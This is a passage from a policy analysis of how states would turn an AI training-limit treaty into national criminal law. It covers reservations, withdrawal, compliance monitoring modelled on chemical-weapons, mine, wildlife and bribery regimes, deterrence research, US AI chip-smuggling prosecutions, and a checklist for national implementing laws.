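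In 2003 a court in Shantou, China, tried a group of Indonesians who had hijacked a Thai tanker. International law treats this as piracy, but China's Criminal Law has no such crime, so the court convicted them of robbery. Prosecutors would have no similar substitute charge for an illegal training run, in which nobody steals or breaks anything.

The Standing Committee can also choose to act slowly. In October 2005 it approved the UN corruption convention, which requires members to criminalise the bribery of foreign officials. China did not add that offence until February 2011, more than five years later, although no court or opposition party was blocking it.

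Hong Kong and Macao need separate laws to punish treaty breaches because mainland China's Criminal Law does not generally apply there. Hong Kong passed its chemical weapons ordinance in 2003, six years after China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty should require members to name every territory with its own criminal law and report on each one.

### Australia: a treaty that gives the centre more power

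In Australia the federal government makes treaties, while the states write most of the criminal law. But the federal parliament has a power over "external affairs", and in 1983 the High Court decided by four votes to three that parliament could use this power to carry out a treaty on subjects that otherwise belong to the states. The ruling allowed the federal government to stop Tasmania from building a dam in a wilderness protected by the World Heritage Convention.

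In a 1996 case on labour law, the High Court limited this by requiring the treaty to be specific enough to direct what member states should do, and the statute to be a reasonable way of doing it. The court struck down a rule on unfair dismissal that went beyond the labour convention it was based on.

A vague treaty can be harder for Australia to implement than a specific one, contrary to the usual assumption. If an AI treaty required Australia to take "appropriate measures", a developer could argue that it was too vague to support a federal crime. A clause that listed the offences would make that argument much harder. Australia's parliament could also rely on its power over companies, but a law based on that power might not cover individuals and universities.

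Canada has nearly the opposite arrangement. Criminal law is federal, but under a 1937 ruling the federal parliament cannot use a treaty to legislate on provincial matters. The federal government could probably make large training runs a crime more easily than it could run a detailed licensing scheme.

### Safeguard clauses and reservations

Before it joins, a government that expects constitutional trouble will want a way to limit its duty to criminalize breaches. Drafters can include a constitutional safeguard clause, like the one in the UN drug trafficking convention that applies to possession for personal use. Any member can rely on the clause at any time without telling the others. A state can instead make a public reservation when it joins, but other members can object, and the Vienna Convention forbids reservations that conflict with a treaty's object and purpose.

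A reservation can bring a state into a treaty but leave its criminal law different from other members'. Article 4 of the UN convention against racial discrimination requires members to make it a crime to spread ideas based on racial superiority or hatred. The United States could not do this under the First Amendment, so when it ratified in 1994 it entered a reservation rejecting any duty to restrict protected speech. The convention gained an important member, but someone who incites racial hatred can get up to five years in prison in Germany, while the same speech is often lawful in the United States, which would then have to refuse extradition.

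The United States would almost certainly want the same reservation to a ban on publishing AI research. It might also repeat the reservation it made to the UN organised crime convention, that federal law may not reach purely local crimes. That reservation should do little harm to an AI treaty, since a large training run is unlikely to be purely local.

Reservations can also exempt a country from a rule that other members still consider important. Bolivia left the 1961 UN drug convention at the start of 2012 because the treaty banned chewing coca leaves, a traditional practice in Bolivia. A year later it rejoined with a reservation that allowed the practice. Fifteen countries objected, including the United States, Britain and Russia, but blocking the reservation would have required objections from a third of the members.

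The disagreement remains even when a treaty forbids reservations. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows none to its main articles, but Congress put a section in the American implementing statute that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Treaty members would not learn of this section by reading only the treaty.

The best compromise for an AI treaty would be to forbid reservations on training runs, concealment and stop orders, but allow them on the publication of research. The permitted reservations should also expire. Under the Council of Europe's criminal law convention on corruption, most reservations last three years unless the state renews them. With a similar rule in an AI treaty, governments would have to defend their reservations regularly, and those they no longer needed would lapse.

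### When a state leaves the treaty

Members can also escape the duty by withdrawing. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Convention between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. The convention requires six months' notice and prevents a state at war from leaving until the war ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, a step other members disputed.

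An AI treaty could lose members for the same reason, if a country outside it seemed to be catching up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long. About 72 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. A departing state could use those four months to build its own data centre, since the ban covers training but not construction.

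Withdrawing from a treaty does not normally repeal the criminal law a state passed to comply with it. When Finland joined the Mine Ban Convention in 2012, its criminal code already contained a new offence of using, making or keeping anti-personnel mines. Giving the United Nations notice of withdrawal ended Finland's duty to have that offence, but only a Finnish statute could remove it. For an AI treaty, this delay could be a useful safeguard. If a government withdrew on 1 May and parliament did not repeal the legal limit on AI training until September, a company that started a training run above the limit in June would still be committing a crime.

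The offence may become unenforceable after a country leaves the treaty if it uses a dynamic reference, which ties the crime to whatever limit the treaty currently sets. A ban on runs above "the limit set under Article IV" makes little sense in a country that Article IV no longer binds, and the legality principle would favour the defendant. The statute should say that the last limit in force continues until parliament changes it. In Britain, this wording would probably also let ministers leave the treaty without a vote in Parliament. The Supreme Court ruled in *Miller* (2017) that ministers could not begin leaving the European Union on their own authority because doing so would change domestic law, but leaving an AI treaty would not have that effect if the crime stayed in place.

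In the United States, withdrawing from the treaty could weaken the legal basis for the crime even if Congress left the statute unchanged. Rosenkranz's *Executing the Treaty Power* describes *Missouri v. Holland* as allowing Congress to implement a treaty with a law it could not otherwise pass. If the treaty ends, that power presumably ends too. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, so a president might be able to undermine the criminal statute by giving notice of withdrawal. This is another reason to base the offence on the commerce power as well.

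If a country withdraws from the treaty and repeals the offence, its own law determines whether it can still punish earlier breaches. American and British law generally allow prosecutions to continue after a repeal. Finland, like much of continental Europe, applies the law in force at the time of judgment if it is more lenient, so repeal normally lets earlier offenders go unpunished. Under that rule, a company with friends in government could break the limit and escape punishment if the country later withdrew and repealed the offence.

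A treaty can require some duties to survive withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a member leaves. An AI treaty could use a much shorter version:

> A Party that withdraws shall keep the offences required by this Agreement in force for twelve months after its withdrawal takes effect, and shall continue to prosecute or extradite anyone suspected of committing them before that period ends.

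A government that left the treaty to race ahead on AI would probably ignore this. It would be more useful against a government that left for other reasons, or one whose courts and prosecutors were still willing to apply the law.

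## Checking whether states have complied and whether it works

Members of an AI treaty would need to check separately whether each country has passed a law, whether the law covers everything the treaty requires, and whether anyone enforces it. Treaty bodies have decades of figures on whether countries have passed laws, fewer figures on whether those laws cover everything required, and very few on enforcement.

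| Regime | Age at latest count | States with a law | States whose law covers the whole duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 28 years | 166 of 193 | 130 |
| Mine Ban Convention | 26 years | 75 of 164, and 43 more that rely on existing laws | No official count |
| Resolution 1540 | 21 years | No total, but 185 of 193 have reported measures taken or planned | No total |
| CITES | 47 years | Most of about 184 | A little over half |

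### Counting laws

The OPCW has the most detailed count. By July 2025, 166 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported an implementing law, up from 142 in 2013. Only nine of the other 27 answered the 2025 questionnaire. The 27 include Kenya and Jamaica, but also Libya and Syria, which both once stockpiled chemical weapons.

Laws against landmines have spread more slowly. On the list kept by the Landmine Monitor, a research project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 31 of 122 treaty members had passed one by the 2002 report (Landmine Monitor, 2002) and 36 of 141 by the 2004 report (Landmine Monitor, 2004). Official figures on the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2019) put the total at 72 of 164 in May 2019, and the Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Preliminary Observations* (2025) put it at 75 six years later.

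The number of members that had reported nothing useful fell from 55 to 46 over those six years, but new laws can explain only three of the nine. The other six reflect a rise, from 37 to 43, in the number of governments stating that their existing laws are good enough. Such a statement may be true, but a government can make it without changing any law. The Dominican Republic, for example, cited rules on weapons, terrorism and money laundering that punish attempts to make, possess, smuggle or traffic in war material, but its description of them does not mention laying a mine (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025).

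Some governments told researchers that they needed no law because they had never possessed mines and had none in the ground (Landmine Monitor (2003)). Countries without frontier AI companies would be tempted to give a similar answer, even though developers might move there to avoid the treaty.

Many of the entries are also old. Comoros last reported in 2004, when it was waiting to elect a parliament that could pass a law. The Republic of the Congo reported in 2009 that a draft was with the government's secretariat. In its latest report, from 2014, Equatorial Guinea cited only the treaty and its accession to it as the legal basis for its ban, which gives judges no penalty to impose.

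The most quoted figure for Resolution 1540, the Security Council's rule on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, is the number of reports. The 1540 Committee (2025) has received them from 185 of the UN's 193 members, but they cover measures that states "plan to take" as well as measures already in force. The Committee sorts the information into a matrix for each country, with a field for each requirement. A matrix shows whether a country has a law on, say, financing nuclear smuggling, but the Committee does not grade the law. It also notes in its *1540 Matrices* that the matrices do not prejudge any discussion of whether a state has complied.

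By 2025, the matrix template had also not been revised since 2017. According to a UN summary of a Security Council debate that year, South Korea asked the Committee to consider whether the template was still adequate. In August 2025, 21 years after the resolution was adopted, the Committee's chair called full implementation "a long-term task" (1540 Committee (2025)).

### Checking what the laws cover

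In 2013 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on seven "initial measures" that every member needs, even one with no chemical industry to declare. They are definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to citizens abroad, a power to make regulations and a national authority to run the system. By July 2025, 130 members reported having all seven, up from 107 in 2013. At that rate, it would take about 33 more years for the remaining 63 to do so.

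An overall compliance score does not show which parts of the law a state is missing. The OPCW found that 150 members reported full criminal penalties for breaking the main ban, but only 132 reported fully applying their criminal law to citizens abroad. At least 18 countries could therefore punish a chemist for making a nerve agent within their borders but might be unable to punish a citizen who made it abroad.

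Governments report these figures themselves. In 2025, 136 members answered the questionnaire, and the OPCW generally left the status of the others unchanged. Between 2013 and 2025, the number of members reporting rules for initial declarations by industry fell from 177 to 159. This is probably because governments gave more accurate answers, since it's unlikely that 18 countries repealed their rules. Some governments told the OPCW that they did not know all of their own laws on chemical weapons, often because ministries had not told the responsible office what they had passed.

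The secretariat of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, grades each country's law itself rather than leaving this to governments. Under the National Legislation Project, which began in 1992, it checks whether the law names the authorities that run the system, prohibits trade that breaks the treaty, penalises such trade, and allows officials to confiscate illegal specimens. A law that generally meets all four requirements goes into Category 1, one that meets some of them into Category 2, and one that meets none into Category 3. By 2022, a little over half of the members were in Category 1.

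An AI treaty should copy this method, because a government can't raise its own grade just by declaring that it complies. Members would have to submit the text of their laws, and the secretariat would grade them on each duty and publish the results. The grade would still cover only the text. China had a Category 1 law during years when it was the world's largest market for illegal ivory.

### Help and pressure

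According to the OPCW, some governments haven't passed chemical weapons laws because they have more urgent problems, an election replaced the politicians who understood the issue, ministries disagree, or staff left and nobody followed up. Only a few countries report that they lack people able to draft the law.

Model laws help mainly with drafting. In 2001 members of the mine treaty received an information kit on writing a law, which drew on the statutes of six countries, including Mali and New Zealand (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2001)). The kit produced no sudden rise in the share of members with a new law, which stayed at about a quarter between the Landmine Monitor's counts of 2002 and 2004. It may still have helped, since 19 countries joined between those counts and most new members start without a law.

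The OPCW also helps countries individually. In the year to July 2025, its lawyers commented on draft or existing laws from six countries. Under its Influential Visitors Programme, it also gave four decision-makers from one country practical advice on getting a bill adopted. Of the 27 members with no reported law, 25 have told the OPCW about a draft, though three of those (Gambia, Niger and Somalia) have abandoned theirs and are starting again. Most of the 27 have a draft but lack a government willing to spend parliamentary time on it.

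The CITES standing committee can put pressure on a country that has no adequate law by recommending that other members stop trading in wildlife with it. It did this to Fiji, a large exporter of live coral, in 2002, and Fiji passed an Endangered and Protected Species Act the same year. Similar recommendations against Mauritania and Somalia in 2004 were still in place well over a decade later. A trade suspension gives a government little reason to act if the country has little legal wildlife trade to lose, or if the government barely controls its territory, as in Somalia for much of that time.

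Access to AI chips would be a stronger incentive. MIRI's draft generally lets members buy chips, but it could make large purchases conditional on the secretariat grading the country's law as complete. A country that wanted to host data centres would then have a commercial reason to legislate quickly. The condition would not influence countries that wanted no chips, but few people there could break a training limit.

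Public grading also seems to help. The US State Department grades countries every year on their efforts against human trafficking, and countries with bad grades can lose some American aid. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) found that this monitoring led countries to make trafficking a crime sooner. An AI secretariat would have no aid to withhold, so its grades might have less effect.

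Governments also respond to their neighbours' laws. In *The Global Diffusion of Law* (2018), Simmons, Paulette Lloyd and Brandon Stewart found that countries tended to make human trafficking a crime after places with good road links to them had done so. They used road networks to measure how easily crime could move between countries. They favour the explanation that governments feared traffickers would move in from stricter countries next door. They also argue that it mattered that people discussed trafficking mainly as organised crime, which governments see as a threat, and less as a human rights abuse.

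This is encouraging for an AI treaty, because each new law would make the remaining lax countries look more exposed. But some governments would welcome a wealthy AI company, whereas none wants traffickers to move in. The study also looks at whether countries passed laws, and many of those laws went unused for years. A survey of 155 countries and territories, published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2009, found that two in five had not recorded any trafficking convictions.

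### Whether anyone uses the law

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery has the most thorough system for checking enforcement. The group's members are the countries in the bribery convention, and two of them lead the examination of a third. The examiners visit the country and question prosecutors, companies, journalists and campaigners. The group then adopts and publishes a report, which the examined country cannot veto.

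The reviews have come in phases that roughly match the three tests. Phase 1 examined whether each country's law met the convention's standards, and Phase 2 examined whether the country had the means to apply that law. Phase 3, which began in 2010, concentrated on enforcement. Since 2016, Phase 4 has looked at each country's particular weaknesses.

By the OECD's own figures, roughly half of the 44 countries then in its anti-bribery convention had not punished anyone for foreign bribery by the end of 2020, nearly 22 years after the convention took effect. Mexico, New Zealand and Turkey were among them. All had passed a law and been through several reviews. The campaign group Transparency International, which uses its own scale, found that only the United States and Switzerland were enforcing actively in 2022.

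A country can lack convictions for foreign bribery even if its government isn't protecting its companies. A small country may have few firms that pay bribes abroad, and the bribes are hard to detect because both sides want to hide them. But New Zealand and Mexico both trade heavily, and it's hard to believe that none of their companies paid a bribe in two decades.

Peer review has done more to change the text of laws. After Britain dropped its investigation of BAE Systems' Saudi arms deals, the Working Group sent examiners back. In 2008 it sharply criticised Britain's old bribery laws and warned that other countries' businesses might start making extra checks on British firms. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The group's pressure was only part of the reason, since British politicians and lawyers had wanted reform for years.

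Foreign prosecutors may have had more effect than reviewers. In *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011), Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found that countries were about twenty times more likely to enforce their own foreign bribery law after the United States had brought a case involving one of their companies or citizens. American prosecutors may have chosen countries that were about to act anyway, though Kaczmarek and Newman tried to account for this. The result also shows how much the system relies on one government. In February 2025 President Trump paused new American foreign bribery cases. The Justice Department resumed them that June under narrower guidelines, which gave weight to whether the bribery had harmed American companies. An AI treaty that relied on American prosecutors would be vulnerable to a similar order.

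Prosecutions under chemical weapons laws are rarer still, and nobody publishes a worldwide total. Apart from Carol Anne Bond's case, the clearest examples are British. In 2010 Ian Davison, a white supremacist who had made ricin at home, was sentenced to ten years in prison for producing a chemical weapon and for terrorism offences. In 2015 Mohammed Ali was sentenced to eight years for trying to buy ricin on the dark web from an undercover FBI agent. The powder he received was harmless, so prosecutors could charge him only with an attempt.

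Paperwork offences, such as exporting without a licence, can be used to convict suppliers. In 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian companies over exports of chemicals to Syria, including isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. The companies had failed to get the required export licences, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had made a weapon with the isopropanol.

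British prosecutors have also charged Russian suspects in the Salisbury attack with using and possessing novichok, contrary to the Chemical Weapons Act. Russia denies involvement, and its constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Yet the OPCW lists Russia among the members whose laws cover all seven initial measures. Counting statutes therefore cannot show whether a government will prosecute people who may have acted on its orders.

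Prosecutions are only one sign of enforcement. British law requires ministers to report to Parliament every year on how the Chemical Weapons Act is working. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that officials collected information from about 350 organisations, licensed 11 to handle the most dangerous chemicals and received five international inspections. It does not give the number of investigations or prosecutions. An AI law should require a similar annual report that includes both numbers.

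Some governments may need help prosecuting offenders as well as drafting laws. The OPCW (2026) reports that its members have recognised the need to help states investigate and prosecute non-state actors for chemical weapons crimes. A small country that found an illegal training run might need similar help, because it might have nobody who could interpret the logs.

### Whether the law changes behaviour

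A treaty could lead states to pass complete laws and prosecute regularly without reducing the conduct those laws forbid. To find out whether a treaty reduces that conduct, researchers need to measure something people hide and estimate how much of it would have happened without the treaty.

In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky used surveys of foreign-owned companies in Vietnam to study the effect of the OECD bribery convention. Since few managers will admit to bribery, the surveys used a list experiment, which doesn't require anyone to confess. Researchers give one random group of managers a list of harmless activities and ask only how many of them the company has done. A second group gets the same list with a bribe added. If the first group averages 2.1 activities and the second 2.4, about 30 percent of companies have paid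 a bribe.

Jensen and Malesky compared companies from countries inside and outside the convention as the stricter Phase 3 reviews took hold. Bribery by companies from member countries fell relative to bribery by the others. Both groups dealt with the same Vietnamese officials over the same period, so a local crackdown is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the laws had existed for years by then, which suggests that scrutiny of enforcement mattered.

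Using the same survey programme, however, Terrence Chapman, Jensen, Malesky and Scott Wolford found signs in *Leakage in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021) that the convention led some companies from countries outside it to bribe more. If competitors stop paying bribes, a bribe may buy a bigger advantage. An AI treaty could have a similar effect, because a limit that slowed developers in member countries would give developers elsewhere more to gain from exceeding it.

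A more basic limit of the Vietnamese evidence as a guide to AI is that it concerns an average across many companies, each of which could pay many bribes. Cutting bribery by a third would be a great success, but a treaty against superintelligence could fail because of one breach. Suppose twenty developers are capable of an illegal run and each has a 5 percent chance of attempting one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries is 64 percent. If criminal law halves each developer's chance, the overall chance falls to 40 percent. That is a real gain, but the treaty would still need inspectors who could stop a run.

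Research on ordinary crime suggests putting more effort into catching offenders than into lengthening sentences. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. It found little evidence that making long sentences longer has much effect. A 50 percent chance of two years in prison and a 10 percent chance of ten years both average one year, but the first should deter more people. Under the first, an offender's colleagues also learn sooner that the law is serious.

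Severity has some effect, at least for short sentences. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early on the condition that anyone who committed another serious offence within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. People with similar records therefore faced very different penalties for reoffending, depending on when they had gone to prison. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2009) found that each extra month left on the old sentence reduced the chance of returning to prison in the following seven months by about 0.16 percentage points.

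Most of these studies concern theft, violence and drugs. An AI executive has far more to lose than a typical burglar, so even a small chance of a short prison sentence might deter them. The evidence supports spending on detection before raising the maximum sentence from ten years to twenty, but we can learn little from it about how to deter founders who think superintelligence will save the world.

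A Danish tax experiment is closer to the problem of a company hiding its computing. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the authorities, who randomly chose some of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers for thorough audits. People hid a substantial share of the income that only they were responsible for reporting, but almost none of the income that employers and banks also reported. Most of them probably declared their salaries accurately because they had no way to hide them, rather than because they were unusually honest.

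Chip sellers and cloud companies could do what the employers and banks do, if they were required to report large customers to the regulator. To hide a breach, a developer would then need to corrupt or deceive its suppliers as well as its own staff. The comparison is weaker where a developer owns the chips, the building and the power supply, because no outside party sees how it uses them.

A regulator can also test its own controls. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a company and applied for a licence to buy radioactive material. They received a genuine licence within 28 days, then altered copies of it to remove the limit on quantity and found suppliers willing to sell. An AI treaty body could similarly try to rent an illegal amount of computing under a false name. Such tests would measure the chance of detection even in a country with no prosecutions.

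### The nearest case: smuggling AI chips

No country has yet prosecuted anyone for training too large a model. The United States has prosecuted people for smuggling AI chips, under export controls that make it a crime to send advanced ones to China without a licence.

| Case | Main allegation or admission | Longest maximum sentence for one count |
|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Two people shipped Nvidia chips, including H100s, through Singapore and Malaysia | 20 years |
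| Florida, November 2025 | Four people conspired to send chips to China and got 400 A100s through | 20 years |
| Texas, December 2025 | A businessman and his company admitted exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | 10 years |
| New York, March 2026 | Three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, diverted servers as part of a scheme worth about $2.5 billion | 20 years |

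The Florida shipment was large enough to matter for a training limit. Its 400 A100 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 93 days at their rated peak, or about 232 days at 40 percent of peak. Prosecutors also accused the group of planning two more shipments of newer chips, which investigators stopped.

The evidence was much like that in any smuggling case, and prosecutors did not need an expert to tell a jury how dangerous a model was. They described shell companies, false shipping documents and payments from China. In the Texas investigation, they accused workers of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

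Actual sentences are likely to be well below the maximums. Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer in Los Angeles, was part of a scheme to send chips with military uses to China. A jury convicted him in 2019 on charges carrying up to 219 years in prison, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to 63 months. For companies, the best recent guide is the case of Cadence, an American maker of chip design software. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to selling its products to a Chinese military university and to pay more than $140 million, or about 3 percent of its 2024 revenue. The maximum fine proposed for an AI treaty would be at least 5 percent of revenue.

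It is hard to know how many smugglers the authorities miss. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On the middle estimate, a shipment the size of the one in Florida would be about 0.3 percent of the year's total. The New York case involved far more hardware, so prosecutors do not pursue only small operators. But the range of the estimate is so wide that the chance of getting caught is largely unknown.

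On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Texas cases, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China. The earlier exports were still illegal, but it's harder to persuade a jury, or an engineer tempted by the money, that a chip is a grave threat to national security when the government has just agreed to its sale. Members of an AI treaty would undermine their own prosecutors in the same way if they kept granting exceptions to favoured companies.

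American prosecutors could mostly reach only sellers and middlemen, because the buyers were in China, where importing the chips was legal. If China joined an AI treaty, it would have to prosecute people who used hidden chips for an illegal run. The American cases can't show whether China would do so.

### A checklist for a national AI treaty law

The mine treaty's checklist for governments has a separate question on each forbidden act, from using mines to transferring them, and on helping or encouraging someone else to commit them (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention). The same approach would suit an AI treaty, with further questions about enforcement.

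1. **Is a statute in force, and does the treaty body have the text?** A draft doesn't count. If the government relies on existing laws, it should name the section that covers each duty.
2. **Does the law cover each offence?** Look separately for illegal training, hiding chips or runs, lying to inspectors, defying an order to stop, attempts, and knowing assistance.
3. **Does the current limit apply?** Find the number in force today, and ask how long the last change took to reach national law.
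4. **Are the maximum penalties high enough?** Calculate the largest possible fine for a company with no sales, and compare the prison terms with the treaty's figures.
5. **Whom can the law reach?** Check companies, executives, government projects, citizens abroad and foreign suspects whom the country will not extradite.
6. **Who would notice a breach?** Name the agency, its budget and the number of inspectors, and check whether chip sellers and cloud companies must report to it.
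7. **Can someone safely report a mistake or a crime?** The protection should start on the same day as the offences.
8. **What happened last year?** Ask for the number of inspections, orders to stop, investigations, charges, convictions and sentences, including sentences that a court suspended.
9. **If nobody was charged, how hard did the agency look?** Ask what share of large data centres it inspected and whether it caught any test purchases.
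10. **Has a minister stopped a case?** The government should give the other members its reasons in writing.
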